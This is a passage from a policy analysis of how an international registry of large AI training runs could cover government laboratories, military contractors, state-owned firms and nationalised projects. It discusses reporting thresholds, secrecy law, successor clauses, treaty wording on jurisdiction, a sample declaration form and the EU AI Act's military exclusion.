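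In China, a state laboratory that opens a chatbot to the public has to file with the internet regulator, as a company does. The first group of approved models, in August 2023, reportedly included one from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and one from an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, alongside models from Baidu and ByteDance. By the end of 2024, the regulator had recorded 302 services. The list helps track chatbots, but it can't show how much training China does, because one large model may support several services and a model that only the army uses isn't on it.

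The table applies these definitions to the three cases. For American rules, it assumes the laboratory in Case A is federal.

| Rule | Case A: public laboratory | Case B: contractor's military version | Case C: state-owned or state-directed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, 2024 | Probably covers a laboratory that a contractor runs; unclear for an agency | Covers the original run; may miss the extra training | Covers firms organised or located in the US |
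| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No registration without sales; other duties uncertain | Contractor registers if large and sends Commerce a report when it deploys the model | Covers firms active in US commerce; registration only if large |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Probably excluded | Contractor has duties but can withhold sensitive details from the public | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
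| China's filing rules | Only if it offers a public service | No filing for a model that only the military uses | Only for its public services |

Case C looks the best covered, and the FRONTIER Act would reveal some government ownership. A large, privately held developer would have to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, so a sovereign wealth fund with a big stake would appear in the company's statement. For a listed company, the threshold would be 50 percent. But many state-owned developers do little or no business in the United States, so their own governments would have to require them to report, and those governments might not want to.

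### When a contractor trains on secret data

In Case B, any rule with a 10^26 FLOP threshold would cover the contractor's original run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It would cover the extra 10^25 FLOP of training on classified data only if the rule required adding the two amounts together.

The FRONTIER Act's threshold counts the original training together with any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, which brings the military version to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The Commerce proposal was less clear. It counted fine-tuning as a form of training but set its threshold for a single run, so the contractor could have argued that the extra 10^25 FLOP was a separate run and too small to report. Commerce might still have learned of it, because once the contractor had reported the original model, the department's questions would have covered any other training under way.

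Under the FRONTIER Act, the contractor would have to send Commerce a report when it delivered the military version for use. It could delay publishing the report while the model was available only under secrecy obligations, and it could remove national-security details from the public version if Commerce received a complete copy. But the bill doesn't count delivery as deployment when the customer mainly intends to develop or evaluate the model. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI companies were for prototypes, so a contractor might not have to report a military model during months of trials.

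The agency that ordered the model wouldn't have to report it either, because the contractor did the training. The gap would be larger if the agency's own staff did the extra training, because the contractor would have nothing new to report and the agency would probably fall outside the definition of a developer.

Filing with an international registry would be harder still. American contractors may share classified information only with people who have a security clearance and a need to know, which would rule out most of the registry's staff. Many US defence contracts also forbid the contractor to release even unclassified information about the work without the contracting officer's written approval. Export controls can apply as well, because giving a foreign official technical data about a military system may legally count as an export. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 likewise covers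 government contractors as well as civil servants, and Chinese criminal law punishes people who illegally give state secrets to foreign organisations.

A contractor required both to report a run and to keep it secret would probably ask the agency for permission to file. The agency might approve a short entry with the month and the approximate FLOP. It might also refuse, since the size of a run can reveal how much data an intelligence service has collected. A contractor that filed anyway would risk losing its contracts and security clearance, and perhaps facing criminal charges, which for most firms would be a bigger risk than a fine for leaving out the entry.

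A country could resolve this conflict in the law that puts the registry into effect, by letting contractors either disclose a few harmless facts or report only to a security-cleared domestic office. But the government would still decide which facts were harmless and what the office sent abroad. Company reporting on classified work would therefore depend on the state's cooperation.

### The case for relying on companies

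The best argument for company reporting is that companies do most of the large training, and no known government run has passed 10^26 FLOP. A registry that opened tomorrow with perfect reports from every company might list nearly all the runs above that threshold. It would also have perhaps only a few dozen filers worldwide.

Companies are also easier to regulate. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for some violations, enough to concern its investors. Even if the US Attorney General could fine a national laboratory, the fine would only move public money from one part of the government to another. Company reporting could also begin before states agree on how to handle military secrets. If negotiators insisted on including every defence ministry from the start, they might get no registry.

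Company reports also give some information about government models, because most of these start from commercial ones. In Case B, the contractor's report on the original model covers about 97 percent of the computation behind the military version. The registry's members wouldn't know that the military version existed, but they would have a rough idea of how capable the original model was, which may be enough to prevent a complete surprise.

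This argument gets weaker as governments do more of their own training. Suppose a laboratory trained the same commercial model further on Solstice, using reinforcement learning. At 40 percent of peak performance, the machine could add 4 × 10^26 FLOP in about 46 days. The company's report would cover only about 43 percent of the total compute, and the extra training might well produce the abilities that worry rival states. A company that lets anyone download its model might not know that an army was training it further.

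Suppliers could fill part of this gap, because even nuclear weapons laboratories buy their supercomputers from companies. If suppliers had to report large deliveries, the registry could record a government's computing capacity without any report from the government. Under the threshold in the 2024 Commerce proposal, a single cluster of about 40,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips would trigger a report.

A supplier usually knows what it has sold but not what the customer does with it. A national laboratory might use 40,000 chips to simulate nuclear explosions, train a language model, or do both in the same week. An agency could buy chips in batches of 30,000 and connect the batches later. Secrecy rules can bind suppliers as they bind other contractors, and a government with its own chipmakers may be able to avoid foreign suppliers altogether.

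Chips can be hard to track even after ordinary commercial sales. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that allegedly reached China through a customer called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. If the world's largest maker of AI chips can lose track of a commercial customer's hardware, supplier reports would be a poor way to monitor a government trying to hide a cluster.

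Company reporting would therefore work well for commercial AI and give some information about government models that build on it. It would be weakest where a government trained a model from scratch or did most of the later training itself. Such runs seem to be rare today, but the registry couldn't confirm that they stayed rare, because a country's entries would look the same whether its defence ministry had trained no large models that year or five. A government could also avoid a contractor's duty to report by having its own laboratory do the next run, which nobody would have to report under most of these rules.

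## What happens to reporting if a government takes over AI development?

A reporting duty on companies can still work under considerable government control, as long as a company does the training and is free to report it. The duty ends when the state itself becomes the developer, as in Case D, the nationalised project. Secrecy orders could stop the reports well before that, even if the duty remained in law.

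Governments can control AI development without owning it. The main ways, from weakest to strongest, are purchase contracts, security conditions, compulsory priority orders, control over release and a public-private consortium. Most of the examples below come from the United States, which moved somewhat toward government control in 2026.

### While companies still do the training

Under a purchase contract, the government is a customer and the company decides what to train. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the limits of a customer's power. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply chain risk and began moving to other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent,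 2026) cites a Pentagon official who said the move was about 90 percent complete by September 2026. By then the two sides were in court. The Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic, but that gave it no say in Anthropic's next training run. If Anthropic had been required to report that run, the requirement would have applied throughout the dispute.

Security conditions give the government some control over who works on a model and what they may tell outsiders. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of leading AI companies as a national-security responsibility, not a private business decision. Belfield says protection against foreign intelligence services might involve windowless secure rooms, a ban on personal devices, and vetting of employees' finances and travel. The company would still choose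 its training runs and have to report them. But security officials might want to approve each report first, and they could object to telling a foreign body where a cluster is.

Under the Defense Production Act, a US law from 1950, the president can require companies to fill government orders before any others. An order to a cloud provider could give a government project first use of 50,000 chips and delay a commercial customer's training run by months. Whoever trained the model would still have to report it if the reporting law covered them. But the act protects companies from penalties for anything they do, or fail to do, because of such an order, so a company that missed a filing deadline because of one might have a good defence.

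According to Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), presidents of both parties have used the act for more and more purposes. The Biden administration based its reporting rules for AI companies on it. The act came up again in February 2026, in the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, Associated Press).

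Priority orders are also part of the best-known official proposal for a national AI project. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) to recommend a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI at least as good as humans at every mental task. All 12 commissioners approved the report. It proposed multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the Pentagon give AI-related items a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders.

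Companies might therefore do most of the training in such a programme, and a company-reporting law could still formally apply to them. The Manhattan Project also relied on companies such as DuPont, which built the plutonium plant at Hanford, and wartime secrecy covered DuPont's work as fully as the government's own. In a modern version, secrecy rules might likewise affect reporting more than ownership of the laboratory does.

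Control over release leaves training decisions with the company but gives the government influence over who gets the model and when. President Trump moved towards such control on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

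The order makes this access voluntary, states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, and doesn't require anyone to report a training run. But companies may find it hard to refuse access. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting framework a de facto licensing system. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

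A review before release wouldn't interfere with a notice the company filed months earlier, at the start of training, but the secrecy around the review might. As of mid-October the administration hadn't published the framework, and one of the open questions Conner lists is whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it also restricted information about those models, American companies might be unable to file with an international registry.

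### When the state becomes a partner or owner

Belfield proposes a public-private partnership between the US government, its allies and leading companies, which would build huge clusters and train frontier models on them. His closest comparison is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds with subcontractors in several allied countries. The partnership would start with a pilot project and grow if the pilot succeeded. Later it would absorb the remaining private and national projects by getting priority access to the newest chips, or even temporary exclusive access. The US government would probably make the main decisions after consulting its partners.

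Whether a company would still have to report depends on who legally does the training. A reporting duty on companies could apply if a lead contractor did the training, in a role like Lockheed Martin's on the F-35, but might not if the partners set up a new public body to do it. Even a new joint company could escape the heavier duties in a law like the FRONTIER Act, because it might have no revenue.

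Companies outside the partnership would keep filing reports, but on smaller runs. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a similar outcome, in which companies remain private but a government project takes so much of the available computing power that nobody else can train a frontier model. Belfield thinks a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is possible by 2030. If the partnership carried out one such run without reporting it, and companies reported 30 runs of 10^27 FLOP each, the registry would list 30 of the 31 runs but only about 13 percent of the computation.

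One advantage of a consortium for a registry is that it could hide the start of a training run less easily than a purely national project could. Belfield argues that the partners would have to tell one another when a run was due, how long it would last, and how much computation and what data it would use. They could pass some of this on to rival states.

With full ownership, the state decides what to train. Whether the reporting duty continues depends on how the state takes over. If it buys all the shares, the company still exists in law and keeps its duties as a state-owned company, as in Case C. If the state moves the engineers, chips and models into a ministry or national laboratory, the reports stop, as in Case D.

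Part-ownership would change reporting much less than a takeover. In July 2026 President Trump planned to discuss government stakes in AI companies with their bosses, according to a BBC report that Masnick (2026) quotes. The government had already taken stakes in US Steel and Intel. OpenAI discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). A 5 percent shareholder can't normally decide what a company trains, and OpenAI would have the same duty to report as before.

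### Forecasts of nationalisation

The United States hasn't nationalised any of its leading AI developers, and most published analyses predict a more gradual increase in government control. *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, predicts that Washington will tighten its control in steps as security worries grow, and will take full ownership only as a last resort. It lists 13 groups of measures, including limits on large-scale research, rules on who may work at a laboratory, share purchases and classification of research.

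The essay's main reason for doubting full nationalisation is that the government can get the control it wants without the cost of ownership. The companies that own the leading laboratories are among the largest in the world, and their AI work is closely tied to the rest of their business. Belfield also considers full nationalisation very unlikely. Buying the companies could cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition.

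One reader of the essay replied that a government really frightened of superintelligent AI would find a way around these obstacles, so they would matter much less. That seems right, since governments have done extraordinary things in wartime. But the authors replied that they expect government involvement to grow over two to five years, which would leave some time to change the reporting rules. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places the United States on the soft path already.

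Other writers say what governments should do, which isn't evidence of what they will do. Ackerman (2026) argues for full public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. The R Street Institute warns in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* that nationalisation would weaken competition and America's position in the world.

### Would reports stop when they mattered most?

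A government is most likely to take over AI development when it thinks the technology has become dangerous or decisive for national power, and it would probably make the work secret. A registry that relies only on company reports could therefore stop receiving reports on the most important training runs just when other states most wanted them. Those runs might also be unusually large. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) defines a Manhattan-style AI effort as one driven by strategic urgency, with roughly 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects.

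This argument depends on a takeover bringing secrecy, which is plausible but not certain. A government might take control to slow AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that concentrating a country's development in one project could make that development easier to slow or halt later, because fewer developers would have to agree. A single project would also be simple to report on if the government were willing.

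Another reply is that other states would notice when the reports stopped. Something like this happened in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb programme. He could infer from the silence that a project probably existed, but not its size or progress. The silence also encouraged a rival state to start its own project, which the designers of a registry would not want.

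Silence from an AI company would be harder to interpret. In 2024 Belfield expected each leading company to do a frontier run only once or twice a year, so six months without a notice could be normal. A secret run could start and finish in that time. A missing report would be a clearer sign if companies had to file every three months even when they had nothing to report. But a government could let a company keep reporting its smaller commercial runs, and then there would be no gap in the reports.

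People, chips and electricity would be harder to hide. The takeover of a famous company would be reported, its data centres would stay where they were, and some of its engineers might object to secret work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, but they are less hopeful about finding secret data centres and would rather track the chips.

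Still, a satellite image of a busy data centre doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one for customers. A rival state would probably know that the project existed, but not how large its latest run was or when it would end. A registry is supposed to provide those facts, so these replies weaken the argument about timing but don't refute it.

### A run that changes hands halfway

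Suppose a company has a cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips, the same number as Solstice, and notifies the registry of a 120-day training run. The cluster performs 10^20 FLOP per second, so the planned total is about 1.04 × 10^27 FLOP. On day 60, the government takes over the company, moves the project into a defence laboratory and classifies it. The laboratory then doubles the number of chips, and the run ends on day 120 with a total of about 1.56 × 10^27 FLOP, 50% more than the company planned.

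A successor clause would pass the company's reporting duty to whoever takes control of the run, including a government body. In this example, the new developer has 30 days to confirm that the run is continuing and must report a final total when it ends.

| Day | Event | Without a successor clause | With a successor clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Company files its notice | Planned total of 1.04 × 10^27 FLOP | Same |
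| 60 | State takes over and classifies the run | No update | Duty passes to the laboratory |
| 90 | Deadline to confirm the run | Nobody has to file | Laboratory confirms, or misses the deadline |
| 120 | Run ends | Planned total still listed | Final total of 1.56 × 10^27 FLOP, or a second missed deadline |

Without the clause, nobody would have broken a rule, but the registry's members couldn't tell whether the laboratory had cancelled the run on day 60, finished it as planned or expanded it. The run's total compute could be anywhere from 5.2 × 10^26 to 1.56 × 10^27 FLOP, or higher if the laboratory had added more chips.

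Under the clause, the laboratory could file a short entry that didn't describe the model, its data or its purpose. If it filed nothing, other states would know by day 90 which government to ask and which run to ask about.

A clause that existed only in domestic law would be weak, because the government taking over the company could exempt itself at the same time. When Britain nationalised the bank Northern Rock in 2008, the Treasury similarly exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act, which normally covers government-owned companies. The reporting duty would be safer in a treaty that made the state answerable to the other members. The registry would then rely on state reporting for runs that changed hands.

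The clause should apply whenever a government takes control of a run, even if ownership doesn't change, because a government could take charge through a contract or a priority order. It should also cover later training of the same model. Otherwise the laboratory could stop the company's run on day 61 and start a "new" one from the half-trained model the next day. The clause still wouldn't cover a model that the laboratory trained from scratch the following year, because no company would have had a reporting duty to pass on.

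## How could states declare their own laboratories and military projects?

A duty on states to report their own training runs is fairly easy to write but harder to carry out, because some office within each state has to get the facts from laboratories and armed forces that are used to keeping them secret.

### Treaty wording that covers government runs

The clearest wording so far for such declarations is in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, published the book in 2025. It argues that AI much smarter than humans would kill everyone, and the draft treaty would create an international agency to stop anyone from building such a system. The drafters offer it as an illustration and say they aren't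 experts in international law.

Under Article IV of the draft, each state must report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to the agency before the run starts. This applies to runs "conducted by the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction".

"The Party" means the state itself, including its ministries and armed forces, and "any entity within its jurisdiction" adds companies, universities and contractors. Together they cover all four cases. The public laboratory in Case A is either part of the state or an entity within its jurisdiction. The contractor in Case B and the state-owned company in Case C are also entities within its jurisdiction, whatever their contracts say about secrecy. When the project in Case D is nationalised, the developer changes from a company to the state, but the same state must report before and after the takeover. A treaty with this wording would therefore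 not need a separate successor clause for runs that change hands.

The draft contains no military exemption. *Article II* defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, regardless of who does the training or why. The agency could allow exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe, if two thirds of its executive council agreed. A defence ministry could perhaps get an exception this way, but it would have to reveal the project to ask for it. The agency would also adapt its checks on chips to the sensitivity of each site. Inspections at a military data centre could therefore be less intrusive, but the state would still have to declare the site.

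The draft goes much further than a registry would. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23. Apertus, the Swiss public model, took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so training it would have been illegal. For smaller runs, the state must hand over the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data.

MIRI researchers revised the draft in November 2025 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The new version also requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. The Pentagon seems unlikely to accept a rule under which a US nuclear weapons laboratory would need a Chinese inspector's signature to fine-tune a model with 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, a very small run by current standards.

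A registry could copy the phrase about who conducts the run and leave out the bans, the approvals and the code. It could also raise the reporting threshold from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, which would exempt nearly all government training runs known today.

### What "jurisdiction or control" means

The draft doesn't define jurisdiction. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, offers a useful guide in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The articles cover activities that could physically harm other countries, such as pollution, so they would apply to AI reporting only by analogy.

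According to the commentary, a state's jurisdiction depends mainly on territory, but it also covers some activities elsewhere, such as those on ships that fly its flag. A data centre on a barge on the high seas would therefore normally fall under the jurisdiction of the barge's flag state.

"Control" covers places where a state is in charge without the legal right to be. The commentary's example is Namibia, which South Africa kept governing after losing the legal authority to do so. Suppose a company trains a large model in occupied territory. Under a treaty that uses the phrase "jurisdiction or control", the occupying state must report the run. The MIRI draft uses only "jurisdiction", so the occupier could argue that it has no legal authority there and therefore no duty to report.

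This meaning of control is narrower than the everyday one. An army that rents chips in a friendly country controls its training run but doesn't govern the place where the chips are. The words "by the Party" cover that case, because the army is part of the state. A registry treaty should therefore include both phrases, or define control to include control over the run itself.

The treaty must also specify how hard a state has to look for unreported runs. The International Law Commission expects states to make reasonable efforts to inform themselves about hazardous activities, but not to guarantee that no harm occurs. *Article IV* makes no such allowance, so a state would breach it by missing a private run that it had no practical way of finding. A fairer rule would require reasonable efforts to find private runs but a complete list of the state's own, so that a government could not benefit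 from failing to ask its army what it was training.

### When a run counts as the state's own

International law has general rules about whose conduct counts as a state's. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) reproduces the standard text, which the UN commission also wrote. The articles aren't a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. They were written to determine when a state is responsible for a breach, but lawyers would probably also use them to interpret "by the Party".

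The simplest rule is that a state is responsible for what its organs do. According to the International Law Commission, organs include government bodies of every kind and at every level, so a defence ministry, an intelligence agency and a provincial AI laboratory would all qualify. The state is responsible even when an organ exceeds its authority. If an army unit trained a large model against orders and nobody reported it, the state would still be in breach of its duty to report.

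The rules also cover bodies that aren't state organs but have legal power to exercise public authority, but only when they are using that power. A private company that runs a prison is a typical example. A contractor that operates a weapons laboratory might qualify for some of its work, but training a model to predict how materials behave probably isn't an exercise of public authority.

Finally, a state is responsible for what people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. Mačák, a legal scholar who has applied this rule to cyber operations, argues that instructions, direction and control are separate tests and that meeting any one is enough. The contractor in Case B would meet the instructions test if the ministry had ordered the training run. Control is harder to prove. In a 1986 case about US support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice required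 "effective control" of the particular operations. A state-owned firm's training run wouldn't automatically count as the state's, because ownership alone isn't enough.

These distinctions matter little for training inside a state's own territory, because the state must report its companies' runs as well as its own. They matter most when the training happens in another country.

| Situation | Whose run is it? | Which state reports? |
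|---|---|---|
| Case A: public laboratory | The state's, if the laboratory is a state organ | The state where the laboratory is |
| Case B: contractor's military version | The contractor's, and also the state's if it ordered the run | The state where the contractor trains the model, and the customer state if different |
| Case C: state-owned company | The company's, unless the state instructed, directed or controlled the run | The state where the company trains the model; also the owner, if it was behind a run abroad |
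| Case D: nationalised project | The state's | The state that took over the project |
| Army renting chips abroad | The army's state | Both the army's state and the host |
| Joint project of two states | Both states', if both take part in the training | Both |

A state couldn't excuse a missing report by citing its own secrecy laws. Under the Centre for International Law's text, conduct can breach an international obligation even if it is lawful at home. A government that joined the registry would therefore have to change any secrecy law that stopped its agencies from reporting.

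### Runs abroad and joint projects

Suppose State X's army rents 50,000 chips from a cloud provider in State Y to train a model. Both states would have to report the training run, X because it conducts the run and Y because the chips are on its territory. The International Law Commission gives priority to the territorial state when claims of jurisdiction compete, but it also expects every state with jurisdiction over an activity to meet its own duties.

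If state X trained a model on chips in state Y, reports from both states would be more useful than a report from one. If Y reported that a foreign customer had used 50,000 chips for sixty days and X declared nothing similar, the registry could ask about the discrepancy. The two states would also need to use the same reference number for the run, so that the registry didn't count it twice.

Y might not know who the customer is, because X's army could rent the chips through a front company. Y could still report the number of chips and the dates, which its cloud provider would know. If Y knew that X was hiding the run and helped anyway, it could share responsibility for the breach, provided that the treaty bound both states. An army that wanted secrecy would do better to rent chips in a country outside the treaty. X would still have to report the run, but if it didn't, there would be no report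 from the other country to reveal the omission.

In a joint project, each state should report the whole run. For example, state X might supply the chips and state Y the engineers and data for a run of 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. If each reported only half, each would report 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

International organisations are harder to cover because they are legally separate from their members. The 2001 articles on state responsibility leave open what such organisations are responsible for. EuroHPC, for example, is an EU body, but its Lumi-AI supercomputer will be in Finland, so Finland would have to report large runs on it. Some organisations, however, have legal immunities that could stop the host state from demanding information. The treaty could avoid this by requiring the members of any shared project to name one state to report for it.

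### From a military laboratory to the registry

The MIRI draft doesn't explain how information would travel from an army laboratory to the international agency. It does require each state to have a domestic agency that enforces the draft's limits on AI research and can penalise researchers and organisations. A registry would need a similar national authority for training runs. If the treaty requires 30 days' notice, the process might work as follows for a laboratory that plans to train a model on 50,000 H100s for sixty days.

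About three months before the run starts, the laboratory's project manager estimates that it will use 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP and tells a compliance officer in the defence ministry over a secure network. The officer needs a security clearance. If the run is part of a special access programme, as the most secret US military projects are known, the project would also have to add the officer to its list of approved people. At a nuclear weapons laboratory, details of the run might also reveal weapon-design information, which US law treats as secret from the moment someone creates it.

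The official who classified the information, or one of that official's superiors, then normally decides what the ministry will release. They might use a file that describes the model, the data and the mission to fill in a form with five short answers.

The form next goes to the national authority. If this is a civilian office, for example in a commerce ministry, it will need a secure room and a few staff with high clearances. These staff check the laboratory's arithmetic and compare the result with other records. If the ministry's purchase records show 100,000 chips at the site and the form implies 50,000, they ask how the other 50,000 are being used. They then add the entry to the country's civilian entries, and the government sends the declaration to the registry. The registry's staff need no national clearance, because the ministry has removed the secrets. When the run ends, the laboratory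 sends a final total through the same offices.

The declaration could stall at any of these steps. The project manager may not know about the duty to declare, or may believe that secrecy rules override it. The compliance officer may wait months for access to the project. The biggest obstacle is likely to be the ministry's decision on release, because an official could lose their career by releasing a secret but risks very little by delaying a form.

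Deadlines would help if missing one had consequences. The treaty's implementing law could require the national authority to send the registry a minimal entry if the ministry hasn't decided within 30 days. Only the head of government could block the entry, and would have to do so in writing. A ministry could then no longer withhold an entry just by delaying, and the head of government would be accountable for any that was blocked.

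A civilian authority is more independent of the army than an office inside the defence ministry, but has less access to military secrets. One compromise is for a civilian office to collect companies' reports and a small office under the head of government to collect those from defence and intelligence agencies. But this second office would hold a list of all the country's secret AI projects, which would make it a target for foreign spies. It should therefore keep only the short forms and leave the full files with the agencies.

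### A model declaration

The declaration could give different readers different amounts of detail. The version below is for the military run in the example.

| Field | What the state files | Who can read it | Likely resistance from a defence ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the run | One state-conducted run, starting in September | All member states | Very strong if the project itself is secret |
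| Size band | Between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP | All member states | Moderate |
| Location | The country; the exact site in a separate annex | Country: all members. Site: a few registry staff | Strong for the exact site |
| Purpose | One of three categories: science, general use or national security | All member states | Weak for the category, strong for any detail |
| Safety tests | Types of test and completion dates, filed after the run | Registry staff | Moderate; very strong for results |

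A size band reveals less than an exact total about a model's training data and the cluster that trained it. If a rival knew that the model had 200 billion parameters, it could use the six-operations rule to infer from an exact total of 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP that the training data came to about 87 trillion tokens. With only the band, it could infer a figure somewhere between 83 trillion and 830 trillion. The rival could also estimate the size of the cluster from the band and the dates, but only to a range of about 48,000 to 480,000 H100s.

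Location is more dangerous to disclose, because a foreign government could use an address to plan espionage or sabotage. The MIRI draft adds to the risk by allowing states to attack AI hardware as a last resort when there is credible evidence of a serious violation. A defence ministry might reasonably worry that its disclosures would be used to choose targets. However, states have accepted this kind of risk before. Scher and colleagues point out that under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic weapons through a classified agreement.

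The results of safety tests may be the most sensitive information a state could declare. If a test shows that a model can break into well-defended computer networks, a civilian developer would see a warning, but a military laboratory may see evidence that its project has succeeded. If a state declared only the types of test it ran, other states would learn that it had looked for dangerous behaviour, but not what it found.

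Who reads the entry also affects what a ministry will agree to. In the book's draft, the agency keeps reports confidential unless it finds a violation. Confidentiality would make it easier for ministries to file but would give other states little reassurance. In the revised version, the United States and China receive information about declared runs so that each can do its own checking.

Scher and colleagues describe a possible intermediate stage in which those two countries would make annual confidential disclosures to each other about their most consequential AI systems. Each would disclose its systems' purposes, capabilities and hardware, and the locations and capacities of its data centres, but not model parameters or algorithms. They would also notify each other before major training runs. This arrangement is closer to a registry than the full treaty is, but it would require more detail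 than the model declaration above.

If negotiators had to drop fields from the declaration, they should keep the run's existence and size band, because other states could then ask about the rest. If a ministry could withhold a run's existence, other states would not know to ask about it.

### When the state reports on itself

The main weakness of state reporting is that governments write their own declarations and can leave out training runs they want to hide. The more important the run, the stronger the temptation to omit it. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They also warn that a domestic search for chips may not reassure other countries if the government conducting the search could sabotage it.

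A national authority can also make a false declaration honestly, because it doesn't know about a secret project. In 1943 a US Senate committee on war spending began asking about the huge plant at Hanford, but the secretary of war persuaded its chairman, Harry Truman, to stop. Truman learned the details of the atomic bomb project only after he became president in April 1945. If those details could be kept from him both as a senator investigating war spending and as vice-president, a civilian office in a commerce ministry could easily miss a secret AI project.

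The most direct remedy for ignorance is a law that requires every agency, explicitly including the armed forces and intelligence services, to report its training runs. Agencies with nothing to declare should also have to file, so that an agency hiding a run would have to make a false written statement.

A senior minister, or the head of government, could then sign an annual statement confirming that every agency had replied and that the declaration included every run above the threshold. Since 2002, US law has similarly required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for knowingly false certificates. A minister who had to sign would have a personal reason to question an implausible reply. The signature would provide much less assurance if the same minister had ordered a secret run.

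Penalties at home could include prosecuting officials who file false reports or banning public spending on undeclared runs. Internationally, the MIRI draft lets its executive council demand extra monitoring, require a state to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. How well this would work depends on who sits on the council and how it votes. In the book's version, the council has 15 members and decides most matters by majority, so even a great power could be outvoted. In the revised version, the council starts with only the United States and China, the two countries with the most computing power, and acts only by consensus, so either could block a penalty against itself.

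Legislatures can check a state's declaration from outside the executive. The Pentagon must report its special access programmes to the defence committees of Congress each year. It can withhold some details about the most sensitive ones from the full committees, but it must still brief their leaders. Those leaders could compare what they know with the declaration and ask about differences. They might need computer usage records as well as budgets, because a sixty-day run on a machine the government already owns might not appear as a separate expense. In countries where the legislature has little independence, such as China, this check would add almost nothing.

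People who work on a hidden run could also report it. The MIRI draft protects officials and contractors who report violations to the agency, cancels any non-disclosure agreement that would stop them, and provides for their asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues think such people could be especially useful in places that foreign intelligence services struggle to monitor, including military facilities. But people can be imprisoned for leaking from those places. A government that has ordered its staff to hide a run is also unlikely to keep its promise to protect whoever reveals it, so an engineer would probably have to leave the country before reporting it.

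## Should national-security runs be exempt, and what do existing AI rules say?

If the treaty has a national-security exemption, a government can keep a training run out of the registry without lying. Most existing AI rules have such an exemption. They typically cover public bodies but exclude defence and national-security work, whoever does it. In a registry treaty, this clause would remove many of the runs that state reporting would otherwise add. A narrower exemption could protect most state secrets by letting states withhold details about a run but not the fact that it took place.

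### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to public bodies as well as companies. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "provider" to include a public authority or agency that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market. The public laboratory in Case A could therefore be a provider under the Act, whereas the American bills leave that unclear.

Article 2 then excludes AI systems that anyone, whether a ministry or a contractor, sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to *Article 2*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the EU's treaties leave national security to member states and that public international law governs defence policy. The EU amended other parts of Article 2 in July 2026 but left the military exclusion unchanged, according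 to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex.

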